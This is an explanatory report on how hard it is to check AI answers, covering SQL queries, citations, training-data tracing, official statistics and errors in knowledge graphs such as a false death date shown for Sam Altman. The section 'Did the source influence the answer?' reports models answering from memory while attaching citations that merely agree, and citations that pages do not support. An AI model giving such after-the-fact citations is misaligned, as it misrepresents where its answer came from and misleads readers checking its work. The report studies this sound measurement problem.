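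When Sullivan and colleagues gave the same queries to GPT-5.4 alone, it repaired them with 90% to 100% accuracy in its best setting. People who finished a repair with a model's help reached 72%, so human review doesn't necessarily make the result more reliable. The comparison is loose because the people were under time pressure and often told the model very little. Of 60 prompts that contained or referred to SQL, 33 included neither the task description nor the table structure. Some participants deliberately withheld information because they wanted a hint rather than a solution.

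### People who can't read SQL

The evidence here is thin. In the main SQLucid study, the 15 of 30 participants who had never used SQL got 5.4 of the eight tasks right on average, compared with 5.9 for the five experts. This is encouraging, but all the participants were university students, and the questions were fairly clearly worded ones from a public benchmark.

An older study, *Explaining Queries over Web Tables to Non-Experts* (Berant, Deutch and colleagues, 2018), recruited 35 online workers without requiring a technical background. Each worker saw 20 questions about Wikipedia tables. For each question, they had to choose the right query from seven candidates or say that none was right. They saw a restatement of each query and a table with the relevant cells highlighted, which is a simple way to show a derivation.

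The workers chose correctly 78.4% of the time. They failed when they saw only the formal queries, which weren't written in SQL. The published figures imply that when all seven queries were wrong, workers recognised this in about 77% of cases and picked a wrong query in the rest. Highlighting reduced the average time for 20 questions from 25 minutes to 16 but didn't improve accuracy.

Restatements can reveal a wrong query that happens to return the right answer. For example, two candidate queries returned 2004, the correct answer to a question about the last year a football team played in the USL A-League. The restatement of one began "maximum value in column Year" and mentioned the league. The other restatement described the earliest year with the highest value in the "Open Cup" column, which is irrelevant to the question.

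Each of these queries covered a single table, so they were much simpler than many that businesses run. None of the studies measured how often people who don't know SQL notice a plausible error in a query written by a current model. Ipeirotis and Zheng leave this question open and suggest that organisations start with staff who can read the SQL.

### When the explanation is wrong

Someone who can't read SQL has to trust the explanation. To write it, SQLucid and the 2018 study use fixed rules that translate each part of the query into words. The wording can be clumsy, but it follows the query closely. For the school query, such rules would keep the column name "K-12", which would give the reader a chance to notice the problem.

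A language model writes more naturally but may change the meaning. It could restate the school query as "the state special school with the most pupils in grades 1 through 12", which would hide the error just as a faulty question template would. The risk is probably highest when the same model writes both the query and the explanation, because it may make the same mistake twice.

*Evaluating SQL Understanding in Large Language Models* (2024) gives examples from models that are now old. One query counted entries in a table of student tryouts. Gemini's explanation was only that the query counted the values in a column called "cName", so a reader wouldn't learn that it was about tryouts.

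Another query sorted Volvo cars by acceleration and took the lowest value. Llama 3 described this as the car with "the fastest acceleration", which the paper counts as a mistake. But if the column records how many seconds a car takes to reach a certain speed, the car with the lowest value does accelerate fastest. To judge the description, a reader needs to know what the column measures, which neither the SQL nor a literal restatement of it shows.

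One way to test a restatement is to have a model rebuild the query from the restatement alone. *BenchPress* (2025), which presents a tool for people who write descriptions of SQL queries, uses this method to measure how much of a query's logic a description preserves. If the rebuilt query differs from the original, the description may have left something out. A match is weaker evidence, since the model may repeat the original mistake.

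Comparing a restatement of the query with the user's question is unreliable too, at least when a model does it. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol turn 305 queries back into questions and rate how similar each was to the original question. This caught only 43 of the 243 wrong queries, and 89 of the ones it missed received the highest similarity score.

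## Are citations to text, or answers from a model's weights, harder to check?

People miss many errors in queries, but that matters less if the alternatives are harder to check. For a single fact, a text citation can be much easier to check than a query. A text-retrieval answer to the Kafr Kasem question might cite the sentence "Borhane Alaouié is a Lebanese film director", which anyone who reads English can compare with the answer in a few seconds. An answer from a model's weights comes with no source to compare it with.

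A text citation still has to pass two separate tests, though: whether the source supports the claim, and whether it influenced the answer.

### Does the source support the claim?

To measure support, researchers usually split an answer into single claims, fetch the page cited for each claim and judge whether the page backs it. When there are thousands of citations, a language model typically does the judging.

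Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, did this for research reports that 14 models wrote after searching the web. They tested separately whether each link opened, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the specific facts. Some of the results:

| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
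| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who opens a few links and glances at the pages would therefore come away with far too much confidence in the report.

The share of claims supported by the cited pages also fell as the models searched more. For GPT-5.4, it fell from 79% with a limit of two searches or other tool calls to 17% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up their sources when they have too many to combine.

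The scoring may exaggerate the problem. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to every uncited sentence before it, although the citation may belong to only some of them. The judge also fails any claim it is unsure about. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

Other measurements of research assistants vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark where citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another where the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Rasheed and colleagues cite a third benchmark, with a range of 40% to 80%. The benchmarks use different tasks and different standards for what counts as support, so these figures don't show whether assistants are improving.

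The same is true of AI Overviews, the summaries that Google displays above its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found nearly one in nine claims unsupported. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which covers only medical questions, found that the cited pages failed to support 53% of the 12,175 statements that an automated judge could score. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation at all. If those are included, only about a third of the factual statements had a citation that supported them. Many of the rest may still be true, but a reader would have to find the evidence elsewhere.

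### Did the source influence the answer?

A model that answers from memory can still attach a supporting document, as in the "Berlin" example. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, estimated how often this happens with a method much like the tests on altered graphs. They took a number, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked again. A model that gave the false number had followed the passages, and one that repeated the original had used its memory. They discarded unclear cases.

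Six small open models (up to 14 billion parameters) answered from memory in 1.2% to 15.7% of the clear cases. Within one family of models, the larger ones generally did so more often. Larger commercial models might do so even more often, but nobody has tested them with this method. The method also covers only claims that contain a number.

The rate depends on how implausible the false date is. For one model it was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years, 8.2% when it moved by 18 to 40, and 16.3% when it moved by 120 or more. A model may therefore have used the passage the first time and rejected it only when the false date looked absurd. An early version of the test changed the text of each passage but not its title, so a model could still read the true date in the title. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

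In the four largest models, between 89% and 100% of answers from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages. Readers therefore can't tell from an answer's format whether it came from memory or from the passages.

Abbas and colleagues also tried an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. It did no better than chance at distinguishing answers based on the cited passage from answers based on memory. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That explanation works well for ordinary use, where even a perfect test of support would miss the problem, but less well for their experiment, where the edited passages contradicted the answers from memory. The entailment model seems to have missed the changed numbers, which is worrying for anyone who relies on such models to check statistics.

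A better signal was how much the passages changed the model's probabilities for the disputed number. On average, it ranked a random answer from memory above a random answer from the passages 79% of the time. But it mostly detects whether a model can produce the original value without the passages. One model could do this for 220 values, yet it still answered from the edited passages in 191 of those cases. Because so few answers came from memory, more than half of the warnings from a detector based on this signal would be false alarms.

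Some models detected the manipulation. In about a quarter of all cases, the largest Qwen model gave the false date along with the true one and a warning that the source looked wrong, which is more useful to a reader than either date alone.

Training that rewards correct answers doesn't seem to make citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan compared a model with three search agents made by training it this way. Two of the agents attached citations after the fact about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often.

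*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) looks for the components inside a model that produce citations and shows that manipulating them can make the model add missing citations. This may improve the citations, but it doesn't give an ordinary reader a way to check one.

### ProvenAI's three measurements

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) presents a system that separately scores whether an answer is correct, whether it cites the right documents, and whether each retrieved document influenced it. On 7,405 questions that each required facts from two Wikipedia articles, a small model answered 53.5% correctly, and its citations scored 71.6% for agreement with the articles that the benchmark lists as necessary. The model could evidently find the right articles and still get the answer wrong.

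Neither figure measures influence. For that, ProvenAI removes one document at a time, as XGRAG does with parts of a graph, and computes a score from 0 to 1:

```
influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words
          + 0.2 × change in the cited documents
```

With ten documents per question, this takes about 11 model runs, so Faizan and Alharthi switched it off for the full test. Their evidence that the documents a model cites can differ from those that influence its answer comes from a single question, which asks whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited the two expected articles. According to the influence scores, one of those articles had little effect on the answer, while seven uncited documents had a substantial effect.

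This evidence is weaker than it looks because the system sets its threshold at the median score for each question, so it will label about half the documents or more as influential almost regardless of their effect on the answer. In this example the scores averaged 0.97, so even the cited document with "weak" influence must have scored at least 0.65. The score also treats any rewording as a change. If the answer went from "yes" to "both were American", the first term would take its maximum value, although the meaning is the same. The experiments on graph citations are more informative, despite having only 25 questions, because they compared each removal with a random one.

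### Scoring the audit trail of a whole report

A long report can contain dozens of claims, and its sources may disagree with each other. For such cases, Rasheed and colleagues define their four measures of auditability as follows:

| Measurement | Definition |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to a source ÷ all claims |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim ÷ all citations |
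| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the report mentions ÷ all such conflicts |
| Audit effort | Average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim |

In the paper's made-up example, an agent reads four sources and makes three claims about whether retrieval improves accuracy. Only one claim has a complete path (coverage 0.33), one citation in four is sound (soundness 0.25), and the report mentions neither of the two conflicts between the sources and its claims (transparency 0). A version of the agent that records each step of its reasoning scores 1 on all three. These scores illustrate the definitions and don't come from a real system.

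Most of the studies above measure something close to soundness. Contradiction transparency is harder to measure because someone has to find every conflict first. It matters because a report can cite good support for each of its claims and still leave out a source that contradicts one of them.

Audit effort comes closest to what people mean by "easier to check". Rasheed and colleagues suggest estimating it automatically by counting the steps and sources in a claim's path. This count could be badly misleading. The K-12 query has a very short derivation, but a reader who doesn't know what the K means can't check the answer by reading it.

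### Tracing an answer to the training data

An answer from a model's weights has no retrieved source, so it can be traced only to the model's training data. There are two main ways to try this.

Text matching is the simpler way to trace a model's answer to its training data. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its own OLMo models, looks for long stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data and displays the documents that contain them. This works because the institute publishes the data. Most companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't do the same for most commercial models.

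If the answer includes "Borhane Alaouié is a Lebanese film director" and a training document contains the same words, the reader has something to check and knows that the model could have learned the fact there. But the model may have learned it from a different page, perhaps one in French or Arabic. The words may also match by coincidence because the phrasing is common. If the model words the fact differently from the training documents, a search for matching text may find nothing even though hundreds of them contain it.

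The other way is to estimate influence, meaning how much a particular document changed the probability of the answer. The direct test would be to train the model again without the document, which is far too expensive to repeat for every document. Influence functions approximate the result:

```
influence of document d on answer a ≈ g(a) · H⁻¹ · g(d)
```

Here g(d) is the change in the weights that would make the document more probable, and g(a) is the change that would make the answer more probable. If the two point in similar directions, learning from the document also pushed the model towards the answer. H describes the curvature of the training error as the weights change, and its inverse rescales the comparison to account for that curvature. For a large model, H is too big to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it too.

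Unlike text matching, this method can find a document that states the fact in different words. It can also give a high score to a document from which the model learned only a similar style of sentence. If a thousand documents state that Alaouié was Lebanese, removing any one of them would change almost nothing, so each could have a tiny influence even though the model learned the fact from them collectively.

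*DataDignity* (2026) tests methods that rank training documents as the likely source of an answer. The study further trained models on a set of documents called FakeWiki, asked them questions, and tried to identify the document behind each answer. Its best method beat the strongest of 11 standard search methods in 41 of 45 combinations of model and question style. The study also found that straightforward questions make the task look too easy because the answer tends to share wording with its source, a clue that is weaker when questions are indirect or disguised.

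A model can also learn to name its sources. *DebugLM* (2026) tags different parts of the training data so that the model can later indicate which part an answer came from. The paper reports accurate tracing with no loss of general ability. But a tag identifies a body of training data rather than a sentence the reader can check, and nobody can add tags to a model after training.

All these methods are useful to developers who want to know why a model behaves as it does. A web search is quicker for someone who only wants to know whether Alaouié was Lebanese.

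### Asking chatbots for official statistics

Statistics make a good test because there is an official figure to compare with. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) tested ChatGPT for Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*. The blog Conversable Economist quotes the details. The researchers asked for a table of growth rates for the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, using the latest issue of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. They sent the same request 25 times:

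| Set-up | Requests | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| A new conversation each time | 10 | 17% |
| One conversation, with the report loaded | 5 | 14% |

Thirty-four percent can't be a share of ten tables, so the percentages are presumably shares of the individual numbers, of which each table should have 56. Surprisingly, loading the report didn't help. The 14% is a rough estimate because it comes from only five requests, but giving the model the right document didn't guarantee that it would copy the right numbers. The quoted account doesn't name the version of ChatGPT, so the results may not apply to current models.

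The IMF's alternative, StatGPT, is an executed-query system. A language model turns the question into a query, which the software sends to an official statistical agency's database. Tebrake and colleagues say this returns the exact published figures "every time".

The IMF is making the case for its own tool here, and its summary of the paper gives no accuracy figures for StatGPT and no comparison between the two. Executing a query should prevent invented numbers, but the query can still retrieve the wrong ones, as the text-to-SQL tests show. Data Stewards' *Research Radar StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data*, a favourable commentary on the paper, warns that if the data is poorly described, a system could return the wrong series, units or period. For instance, a system asked for "inflation" might use whichever price index is easiest to find.

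*Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, an IMF slide presentation (Tebrake, 2025), compares a chatbot's debt figure of 117.1 with the official figures of 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. The chatbot's number is wrong on either definition. A query would return an official figure, but if the user had asked only for "debt", the model writing the query would still have to choose between gross and net.

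The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) describes an independent but much smaller trial. In June 2025, its authors asked several chatbots and search tools for the UK's quarterly growth in 1973. Some of the answers, next to those of the Office for National Statistics (ONS):

| Source | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
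| Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Copilot, first attempt | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Copilot, second attempt | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Perplexity | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Llama, no web access, first attempt | 0.5% | −0.4% | −0.7% | 0.6% |

Llama had to answer from its weights and gave four different sets of figures in four attempts. Asking again is therefore an easy way to expose a guess, although a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

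The trial covered one question about an obscure period, and the tools have changed a lot since the trial. Checking an answer against an official figure also isn't always simple. At least two ONS pages gave different numbers for what appeared to be the same measure, apparently because the ONS had revised its 1973 figures. Some of the near misses in the table could therefore be accurate copies of older figures. A reader can only find out if the tool gives the exact page and its date.

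The paper recommends connecting StatGPT to British data, though its authors had only seen demonstrations of it. It also describes a step that the IMF's claim glosses over. After the database returns the figures, a language model reads them and writes the answer, so a cautious user would want to see the query result as well.

### Structured data doesn't make citing easy

If a model reads a table and writes the answer itself, it also has to work out which cells support that answer. Small models are very bad at this. *VITAB-A* (Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) gave models a table, a question and the correct answer, and asked them to name the supporting cells by row and column, such as B3. It used 200 tables in each of three formats, which were Markdown (a plain-text table layout), JSON (nested lists of labelled values) and images.

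| Average for four small open models | Markdown | JSON | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the question correctly | 55.1% | 55.2% | 48.7% |
| Named the right cells | 25.6% | 0.9% | 33.9% |
| Named the right row | 71.6% | 5.9% | 61.0% |
| Named the right column | 30.0% | 26.2% | 44.2% |

The models answered questions equally well from Markdown and JSON, but with JSON they couldn't say where the answer was. A JSON file has no visible grid, and the models may have lost count of the rows. This matters because software often passes data to models as JSON.

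The models in the table have only about 4 billion parameters, and much larger ones would probably do better. But an executed query avoids the problem altogether, because the database can record the rows it used.

*TRACEBACK* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy for answers that a model has already written. Suppose a table lists energy sources, and someone asks for the most efficient one that costs at most $50 per megawatt-hour and has a scalability rating of at least 3. The answer is wind power, at 30–45% efficiency. To check it, the reader needs the cell with that figure and also the costs and ratings that ruled out the alternatives. The method picks out the relevant columns, writes a filter to find the relevant rows, splits the question into smaller ones and finds the cells that answer each. It then links each phrase of the answer to its cells.

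On one set of Wikipedia tables, 94% of the rows it named were correct, and it found 93% of those it should have. On another set, these figures were 71% and 80%, compared with at most 50% and 75% for the older methods. These results are for rows, and finding the exact cell is harder. (The answer keys are a problem here as well. Anvekar and colleagues found errors in 22% and 55% of the samples they checked from two parts of an earlier benchmark, so they labelled about 1,500 examples again by hand.)

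TraceBack starts from the finished answer and looks for cells that would support it, so its results have the usual limits of citations added after the fact. It also writes a filter much like a database query to find the rows, so if the table is already in a database, one might as well query it for the answer. TraceBack makes most sense for tables in PDFs or on web pages, where there may be no database to query.

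### What a passage keeps and a statement loses

A passage has some advantages over a bare statement such as (Borhane Alaouié, nationality, Lebanese). The surrounding sentences can show which Alaouié the writer means, or that the software misread the text, as in the *Meesaya Murukku* case.

Hedging is easy to lose too. If a biographer writes that a director was "probably born in Beirut", software may store (director, born in, Beirut), and every answer drawn from that statement will sound certain. Software can also drop dates. "The team plays at Bright House Field" was true when someone wrote it, but a reader who saw the article's date would at least know that the name might have changed.

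Graphs can store some of this information. Wikidata, for example, lets editors attach dates and references to a statement. But someone has to record them, the query has to request them, and the answer has to display them.

An AI assistant that has the source text may still leave out important context. OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) warns that assistants can drop the period a figure refers to, a footnote about a revision or a note on methods. It cites a 2025 study in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted research articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction, though a careful reader who opened an article's current page would have a good chance of seeing the notice.

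### Nobody has compared the effort of checking

No published study appears to have given people the same questions with all four kinds of answer and measured how long checking took or how many errors they caused. *PaperTrail* (2026), which presents a tool that matches claims in AI answers to evidence in research papers, notes that little work has examined how experts use such evidence.

The existing figures don't show which kind of answer is harder to check. Students spent a median of eight minutes judging a faulty SQL query as a whole, but there is no matching figure for the same question answered with text citations. Comparing those eight minutes with the seconds it takes to check Alaouié's nationality in a sentence would be misleading.

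The result would probably depend on the question. For one well-documented fact, most people would surely find a short passage easier to check than a query. For a total over 10,000 sales records, there may be no passage to cite, and in that case the only practical option is to check the query and run it again. A useful study would include both kinds of question, plant errors in some answers, and test both people who can read SQL and people who can't.

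## How do wrong and outdated facts in a curated graph reach answers?

On August 12, 2026, Google Search wrongly showed that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had died that day. The false date appeared in his knowledge panel, the box of facts that Google displays with its search results. The panel had the right field for the right person, but the date in it came from vandalism on Wikipedia, not from a misread question or a model's fabrication.

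### From a Wikipedia edit to a knowledge panel

Wikipedia records the time of every edit, so the sequence of events there is easy to reconstruct. Most of the times below come from *Google Search told the world Sam Altman had died*, a report by the technology site tbreak that draws on the Wikipedia page's revision history.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:47 | An editor rewrites Altman's biography to claim that someone assassinated him in Seattle that day |
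| 10:29 | A volunteer reverts the edit |
| 12:36 | Someone posts a screenshot of Google's panel with a date of death |
| 12:39 | Another account puts the death date back on Wikipedia, and volunteers remove it within minutes |
| By 20:19 | Google has announced that the date no longer appears |

The first false edit therefore lasted 42 minutes. *Wikipedia editors save Sam Altman's life* (Kolbe, Bri and colleagues, 2026), an article in the newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write for each other, gives the same figure. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, said volunteers had reverted the day's bad edits in 1 to 43 minutes. Only accounts at least four days old with at least 10 edits could then change the page.

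Nobody outside Google knows how long the panel was wrong. Someone posted the screenshot two hours after the first revert, which suggests that the panel lagged behind Wikipedia, but they could have taken it earlier. As onyxdigital (2026) notes in the personal blog post *The correction runs on a different clock*, Google publishes no record of when its panels change.

*Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead* (McNeal, 2026) quotes Google's brief explanation in full. Google said the error "was not a manual change by Google" and that vandalism of public sources can affect what appears in Search. The statement doesn't explain how a sentence in a biography became a value in a date field, or why no other source overrode it. Google builds its panels from hundreds of web sources, according to InternetUA's *Пошук Google "вбив" CEO OpenAI* (2026), a Ukrainian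 news report. Google had earlier listed the rapper Eminem as dead. It said then that it had systems meant to detect problems in its Knowledge Graph, the store of facts behind the panels, as PhoneArena's *Last weekend Google spread the date that Eminem died* reported.

The panel on Altman gave a date of death but still described him as the current "CEO of OpenAI". The blog post suggests never displaying a date of death beside a current job, a simple rule that would have caught this contradiction.

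According to tbreak, the date in the false death report came from the Knowledge Graph and not from AI Overviews. A system that looks facts up in a graph can repeat a falsehood without using a language model. Some accounts blame AI instead, including the OECD incident monitor's *Google AI System Displays False Death Report of OpenAI CEO*, which has a machine-written summary that attributes the case to an "AI system".

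Siri, Apple's voice assistant, made a similar mistake in July 2018. A boy asked it how old the comic-book writer Stan Lee was, and it replied that Lee had died on July 2. Gizmodo's *Siri Erroneously Told People Stan Lee Was Dead* (2018) traced the error to a Wikidata user who had added a false date of death. The error seems to have lasted less than a day, and Apple declined to comment.

This time the user entered the false date directly into the graph, so no software had to extract it from a biography. The boy hadn't asked about Lee's death, but a program that calculates someone's age presumably has to check whether they are still alive, so a wrong date of death affects answers about age too.

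Answers drawn from text can also repeat false information. According to the same blog post, in June 2026 DuckDuckGo's AI answer tool gave users the false claim that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies. The tool had combined a Reddit hoax, a fake local news site and a real report of a rabies death in Ohio.

### What Wikidata stores with a statement

Wikidata has more than one value for benzene's median lethal dose, the amount that kills half of a tested population. One statement gives about 4,700 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and another gives about 88. The two values needn't conflict, because the dose depends on the animal and on how the substance enters its body.

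The example comes from Lima, Rodrigues and colleagues (2024), in *KIF*, which presents software for querying many sources as if they were all part of Wikidata. They use it to explain three things that Wikidata can attach to a statement:

- Qualifiers narrow down what the statement means. The figure of 4,700 has two, which specify laboratory mice and administration by mouth. For a job, qualifiers can give the start and end dates.
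- References record where the statement came from. The same figure has one to PubChem, a public chemistry database, with the record number and a date in April 2024, and another to a page on the website of the US Centers for Disease Control.
- A rank marks the statement as preferred, normal or deprecated. Both benzene figures have normal rank.

Wikidata also publishes a simplified version of each statement as a single triple, which it calls "truthy". For the mouse figure, this is:

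```
(benzene, median lethal dose, 4700)
```

This triple omits the unit, the margin of error, any mention of mice, the method and both sources. A language model that receives it and the matching triple for 88 cannot tell what each figure applies to. If the model picks one and adds a plausible unit, its answer could be off by a factor of more than 50 even though it is based on a real statement.

Rank is a partial exception. Wikidata applies the ranks before it produces the simple triples, leaving out deprecated values, and normal values too if there is a preferred one. But developers who build their own triples from the full data can easily skip this step, and then a value that editors had marked as wrong looks like any other.

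When the references are lost, someone checking an answer can trace it back to the triple but no further, even if an editor once recorded the exact page.

### How many statements have a usable reference?

A system could guard against errors by ignoring statements without a reference. This rule might well have excluded the Altman edit, which Wikipedia's automated tools flagged as a possible unreferenced addition, according to onyxdigital. But it would also exclude every true statement that lacks a reference.

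No recent study appears to have measured how large that drawback would be across all of Wikidata. In 2021, Amaral and colleagues assessed Wikidata's sources in several languages for relevance, authority and ease of access, but the graph has changed a lot since. The best current evidence covers a few small groups of entries. In *SQuIREL*, Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão (2026) scored the references in entries for oil paintings from Brazil and France and for writers from Nigeria and the UK.

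They left out references that only record an import from Wikipedia or one of its sister projects, because Wikidata's own policy doesn't accept these as sources. The rest go into a score between 0 and 1:

```
score = (0.5 × references + 0.5 × different references) / statements
```

(Anything above 1 counts as 1.) Suppose an entry for a painting has ten statements, and six of them cite the same museum catalogue. The score is (3 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.35. If the six cited different sources, the score would be 0.6. If all six were imports from Portuguese Wikipedia, it would be 0, although a simple count of references would still be six.

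Most of the 852 Brazilian paintings scored close to zero, and only a small group had several references. Scores for the 901 French paintings varied widely. UK writers scored significantly higher than Nigerian writers. Requiring references would therefore remove far more of Wikidata's content on Brazilian art than on French art, and might leave a system able to give reliable answers about France but hardly any about Brazil.

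Nwachukwu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't explain the gap. Editors may have neglected the Brazilian paintings, or there may be fewer sources to cite. The score also gives a reference the same credit whether or not the linked page supports the statement.

### Errors that look like good data

Vandalism is often easy to recognise once someone looks at it, but other errors are much harder to spot because every part of them looks legitimate.

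Circular sourcing is one way a wrong fact can reach an answer. Someone adds an unsourced claim to Wikipedia, a hurried journalist repeats it, and an editor then cites the article as the source. The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this "citogenesis" in 2011. If a graph imports the claim from both Wikipedia and the newspaper, a derivation will show two seemingly independent ways to reach the answer, although both go back to the same unsourced sentence.

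Software can also misread a correct source. Around 2013, Google's panel listed the writer Amy Wilentz as dead because her Wikipedia page mentioned her father's death, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google*, a short news post. In the *Meesaya Murukku* error, software similarly mistook a film's nationality for its director's. Checking the source quickly reveals either mistake, provided the system kept a link to it.

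If a graph lists one man under two identifiers, a query can miss facts about him, as happened with Aldobrandino's father, or count him twice. If it merges two people who share a name, a query can find the entry through a fact about one of them and return a fact about the other. Suppose a graph merged Borhane Alaouié with a namesake from Morocco. The film would still have the right director, and a reliable source would support the statement that a Borhane Alaouié was Moroccan. To find the error, a reader would have to notice that the two sources describe different men.

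A statement with no end date can become false without anyone editing it. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRAG*, give the made-up example of a graph in which Bob works at Zelo, a company that ceased operations in 2020. The statement was accurate when someone entered it, and its source may still support it. The error is detectable only from a second fact, that the company has closed. Even when editors record an end date, a system that reads only the simple triples won't see it and may list Bob's old and new employers side by side.

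People can also deliberately corrupt a public graph to mislead the systems that read it, and such changes may be subtler than a false report of a famous person's death.

### Gaps that look like "no"

If someone asks for all living Lebanese film directors and the query selects those without a date of death, the results will include every dead director whose date of death nobody has entered. This is the reverse of the Altman error and is probably much more common, because it can happen without vandalism.

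The meaning of a missing entry depends on whether the data is complete. A payroll table normally is, so a person whose name isn't in it isn't on the payroll. A volunteer-built graph is never complete, and a missing fact usually means only that nobody has added it. A query treats both kinds of data the same way, so a condition such as "has no date of death" succeeds whenever no date is recorded, whether or not the data is complete.

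Wikidata does have a way to express the difference. As Lima and colleagues explain, a statement can give a property a specific value, an unspecified value or explicitly no value. For dates of death, the possibilities look like this:

| What the graph contains | What it means |
|---|---|
| A date | The person died on that date |
| An unspecified value | The person has died, but the date is missing |
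| No value | There is no date of death, so the person is alive |
| No statement at all | Nobody has recorded anything |

A careful query would treat the last two rows differently, but this helps only if editors enter "no value", and they have little reason to do that for most properties of most people.

The gaps are also uneven. Nwachukwu and colleagues grouped the writers by how detailed their entries were. The least detailed group, whose entries had hardly any qualifiers, contained 66% of the Nigerian women and 80% of the Nigerian men, compared with about a third of the British writers. Start and end dates are qualifiers, so a question such as "Who held this post in 2010?" is much more likely to fail for a Nigerian writer. A comparison between the two countries could mistake this difference in the data for a real one.

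The safest response to missing data is to report it, as Nasir and colleagues did for the healthcare provider with no figures, but most interfaces return a shorter list without indicating that anything is missing.

### How quickly do facts go out of date?

Karhade (2026) argues in *Not All Memories Age the Same* that discounting older statements is a bad defence against outdated facts if the same rule applies to every kind of fact. In a cancer patient's records as of March 2025, for example, a genetic mutation found in 2021 is still present and still matters for treatment, but a drug regimen from 2023 is out of date because doctors have replaced it. A rule based on age alone would discount the mutation more than the old regimen.

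Karhade studied how long values last in the revision histories of 107 Wikipedia articles and in 1,163 simulated patient records. A value lasts until a meaningfully different one replaces it. For example, if a patient's blood pressure is 120/80 twice in a row, the second reading confirms the first, but a next reading of 145/95 replaces them. The method compares values of different kinds by their similarity in meaning, as XGRAG does with answers.

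The lifetimes follow a curve with two settings:

```
share still current after t days = exp(−(t/τ)^κ)
```

Here τ sets the timescale, and κ determines how a value's age affects its chance of changing. With κ = 1, age makes no difference. In every group of Wikipedia facts, κ was below 1, so the longer a value had lasted, the less likely it was to change soon.

Suppose, for illustration, that τ is 100 days and κ is 0.5. About 37% of new values survive the first 100 days, and 66% of those survive the next 100. If κ were 1, only 37% of those remaining after the first 100 days would survive the next 100.

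Nine of the ten groups in the simulated patient records followed the same pattern. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which became more likely to change with time, as expected for treatments that run for a fixed course. When Karhade applied a single rate of decline to all facts, the results were 18 times worse than with no adjustment for age.

So a recent statement may need checking more than an old one, at least on Wikipedia. But part of this pattern may not reflect changes in the world. Editors tend to remove bad edits quickly, and under this definition the reversal of a false edit could count as a replacement. The false edit saying that Altman had died would then count as a fact that lasted 42 minutes. Grouping fast-changing facts with stable ones also lowers κ, because the fast-changing ones are replaced early and the stable ones remain.

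The definition also misses the most troublesome cases, because it registers a change only when someone enters a new value. If Bob's employer closed in 2020 and nobody updated the graph, his job would count as a long-lasting fact and look more trustworthy every year.

### How errors add up

Even a low error rate can affect many answers, because most answers use more than one statement. Suppose 2% of the statements in a graph are wrong and the errors are independent. The chance that a set of statements contains at least one error is then:

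```
2 statements:    1 − 0.98²   =  4.0%
3 statements:    1 − 0.98³   =  5.9%
200 statements:  1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ = 98.2%
```

Answering the Kafr Kasem question takes two statements, and asking for the capital of the director's country would take three. An error in any of these statements usually makes the answer wrong. But if the graph named the wrong director and that person was also Lebanese, the answer to the original question would still be "Lebanese".

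In practice errors tend to cluster, for instance because they came from the same faulty import. If the three statements in a path were always right or wrong together, only 2% of paths would contain an error. If no path contained more than one error, 6% of paths would contain one, so 5.9% is close to the worst case.

A total over 200 statements almost certainly includes an error, and on average it includes four. Whether this matters depends on the calculation. Suppose the graph lists 200 living directors with an average age of 50, and someone has typed 1785 instead of 1985 as the birth year of one of them:

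| Question (asked in 2026) | Effect of the typing error |
|---|---|
| How many directors are there? | None |
| What is their average age? | 51 instead of 50 |
| Who is the oldest? | A 41-year-old, with an age of 241 |

Questions about the oldest, largest or most recent item are especially risky because they pick out extreme values, and errors are more likely than correct values to be extreme. An age of 241 is obviously wrong, but if the typing error had produced a birth year of 1925, the answer would be a director aged 101, which few readers would question.

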